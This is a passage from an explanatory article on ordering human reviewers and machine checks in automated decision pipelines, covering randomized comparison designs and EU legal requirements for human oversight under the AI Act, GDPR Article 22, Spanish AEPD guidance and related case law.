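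The agency can use fewer decisions if it runs both orders on the same ones, with a different person in each order. The judges then read only the decisions on which the two final answers differ. If the orders had 200 errors in common, about 52,500 decisions would be enough, and the judges would read about 1,000 of them. But the agency pays for every review twice. If even that is too expensive, it can choose between two such similar orders by cost or by how serious their errors are.

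Random assignment has to happen before anyone sees the case. Otherwise, reviewers can choose which cases go into which group, as radiologists did in the German mammography study. If reviewers switch positions from case to case, habits from one position could carry over to the other and blur the result. Assigning whole weeks to one order or the other avoids this but requires a larger sample, because decisions made in the same week by the same people tend to be similar.

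Letting some decisions skip the reviewer can show how an earlier human stage behaves when nobody will check its work, and whether claimants contest unreviewed decisions more often. The saved versions show what the machine would have sent out, but they can't show either of these effects. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the agency can send the skipped decisions to the independent judges before they take effect.

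### What the law fixes in advance

The law may rule out some arrangements before an agency measures anything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

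The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. According to an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, the two people may come from the same organization and one may be the system's operator. Both must check the match after the system produces it and before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, though the word "separately" suggests not.

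These duties have not yet started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. Older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after those dates, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

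Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, according to the text quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Article 22 could therefore cover a pipeline in which a machine clears 7,000 decisions that nobody reads, even if people read the other 3,000.

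A signature at the end isn't enough to avoid the rule. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, should consider all the relevant data, and must be able to step in before the decision applies to the person. Reviewers also need enough time. In the AEPD's example, someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

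Reviewers can have formal authority to override a decision but little practical ability to do so. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a system that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they faced heavy workloads, unclear guidelines, organizational pressure and a lack of training. An agency can check its own records for the same problem by measuring how often reviewers change wrong decisions.

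According to the AEPD, the EU's highest court also ruled in 2023, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in another organization's decision. A person placed after the score may therefore come too late if they simply follow it.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, but an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament must wait until Parliament has its own position, so the existing article still applies (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy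 concerns*).

The law can also limit how an organization tests its pipeline. When a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions under the AI Act's testing rules, the people affected must generally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the system's decisions must be reversible, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Where consent is required, the provider can randomize only the cases of people who agree to take part, and those cases may differ from the rest.

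Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 specifies whether the reviewer should come first or last among the checks, or judge before seeing the machine's answer. Both focus more on whether the reviewer can change the result. This creates a problem for the order with fewer errors in the running example, in which the machine edits last. The machine would change about 582 of the person's decisions, and nobody would look at those changes before they took effect.

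The agency could have a colleague of the reviewer decide whether to accept each one. At the earlier price of $10 a case, this would cost about $5,800. The colleague would have to be right 67 percent of the time to match the 288 errors left by the machine's edits alone. At 80 percent, about 214 errors would remain.
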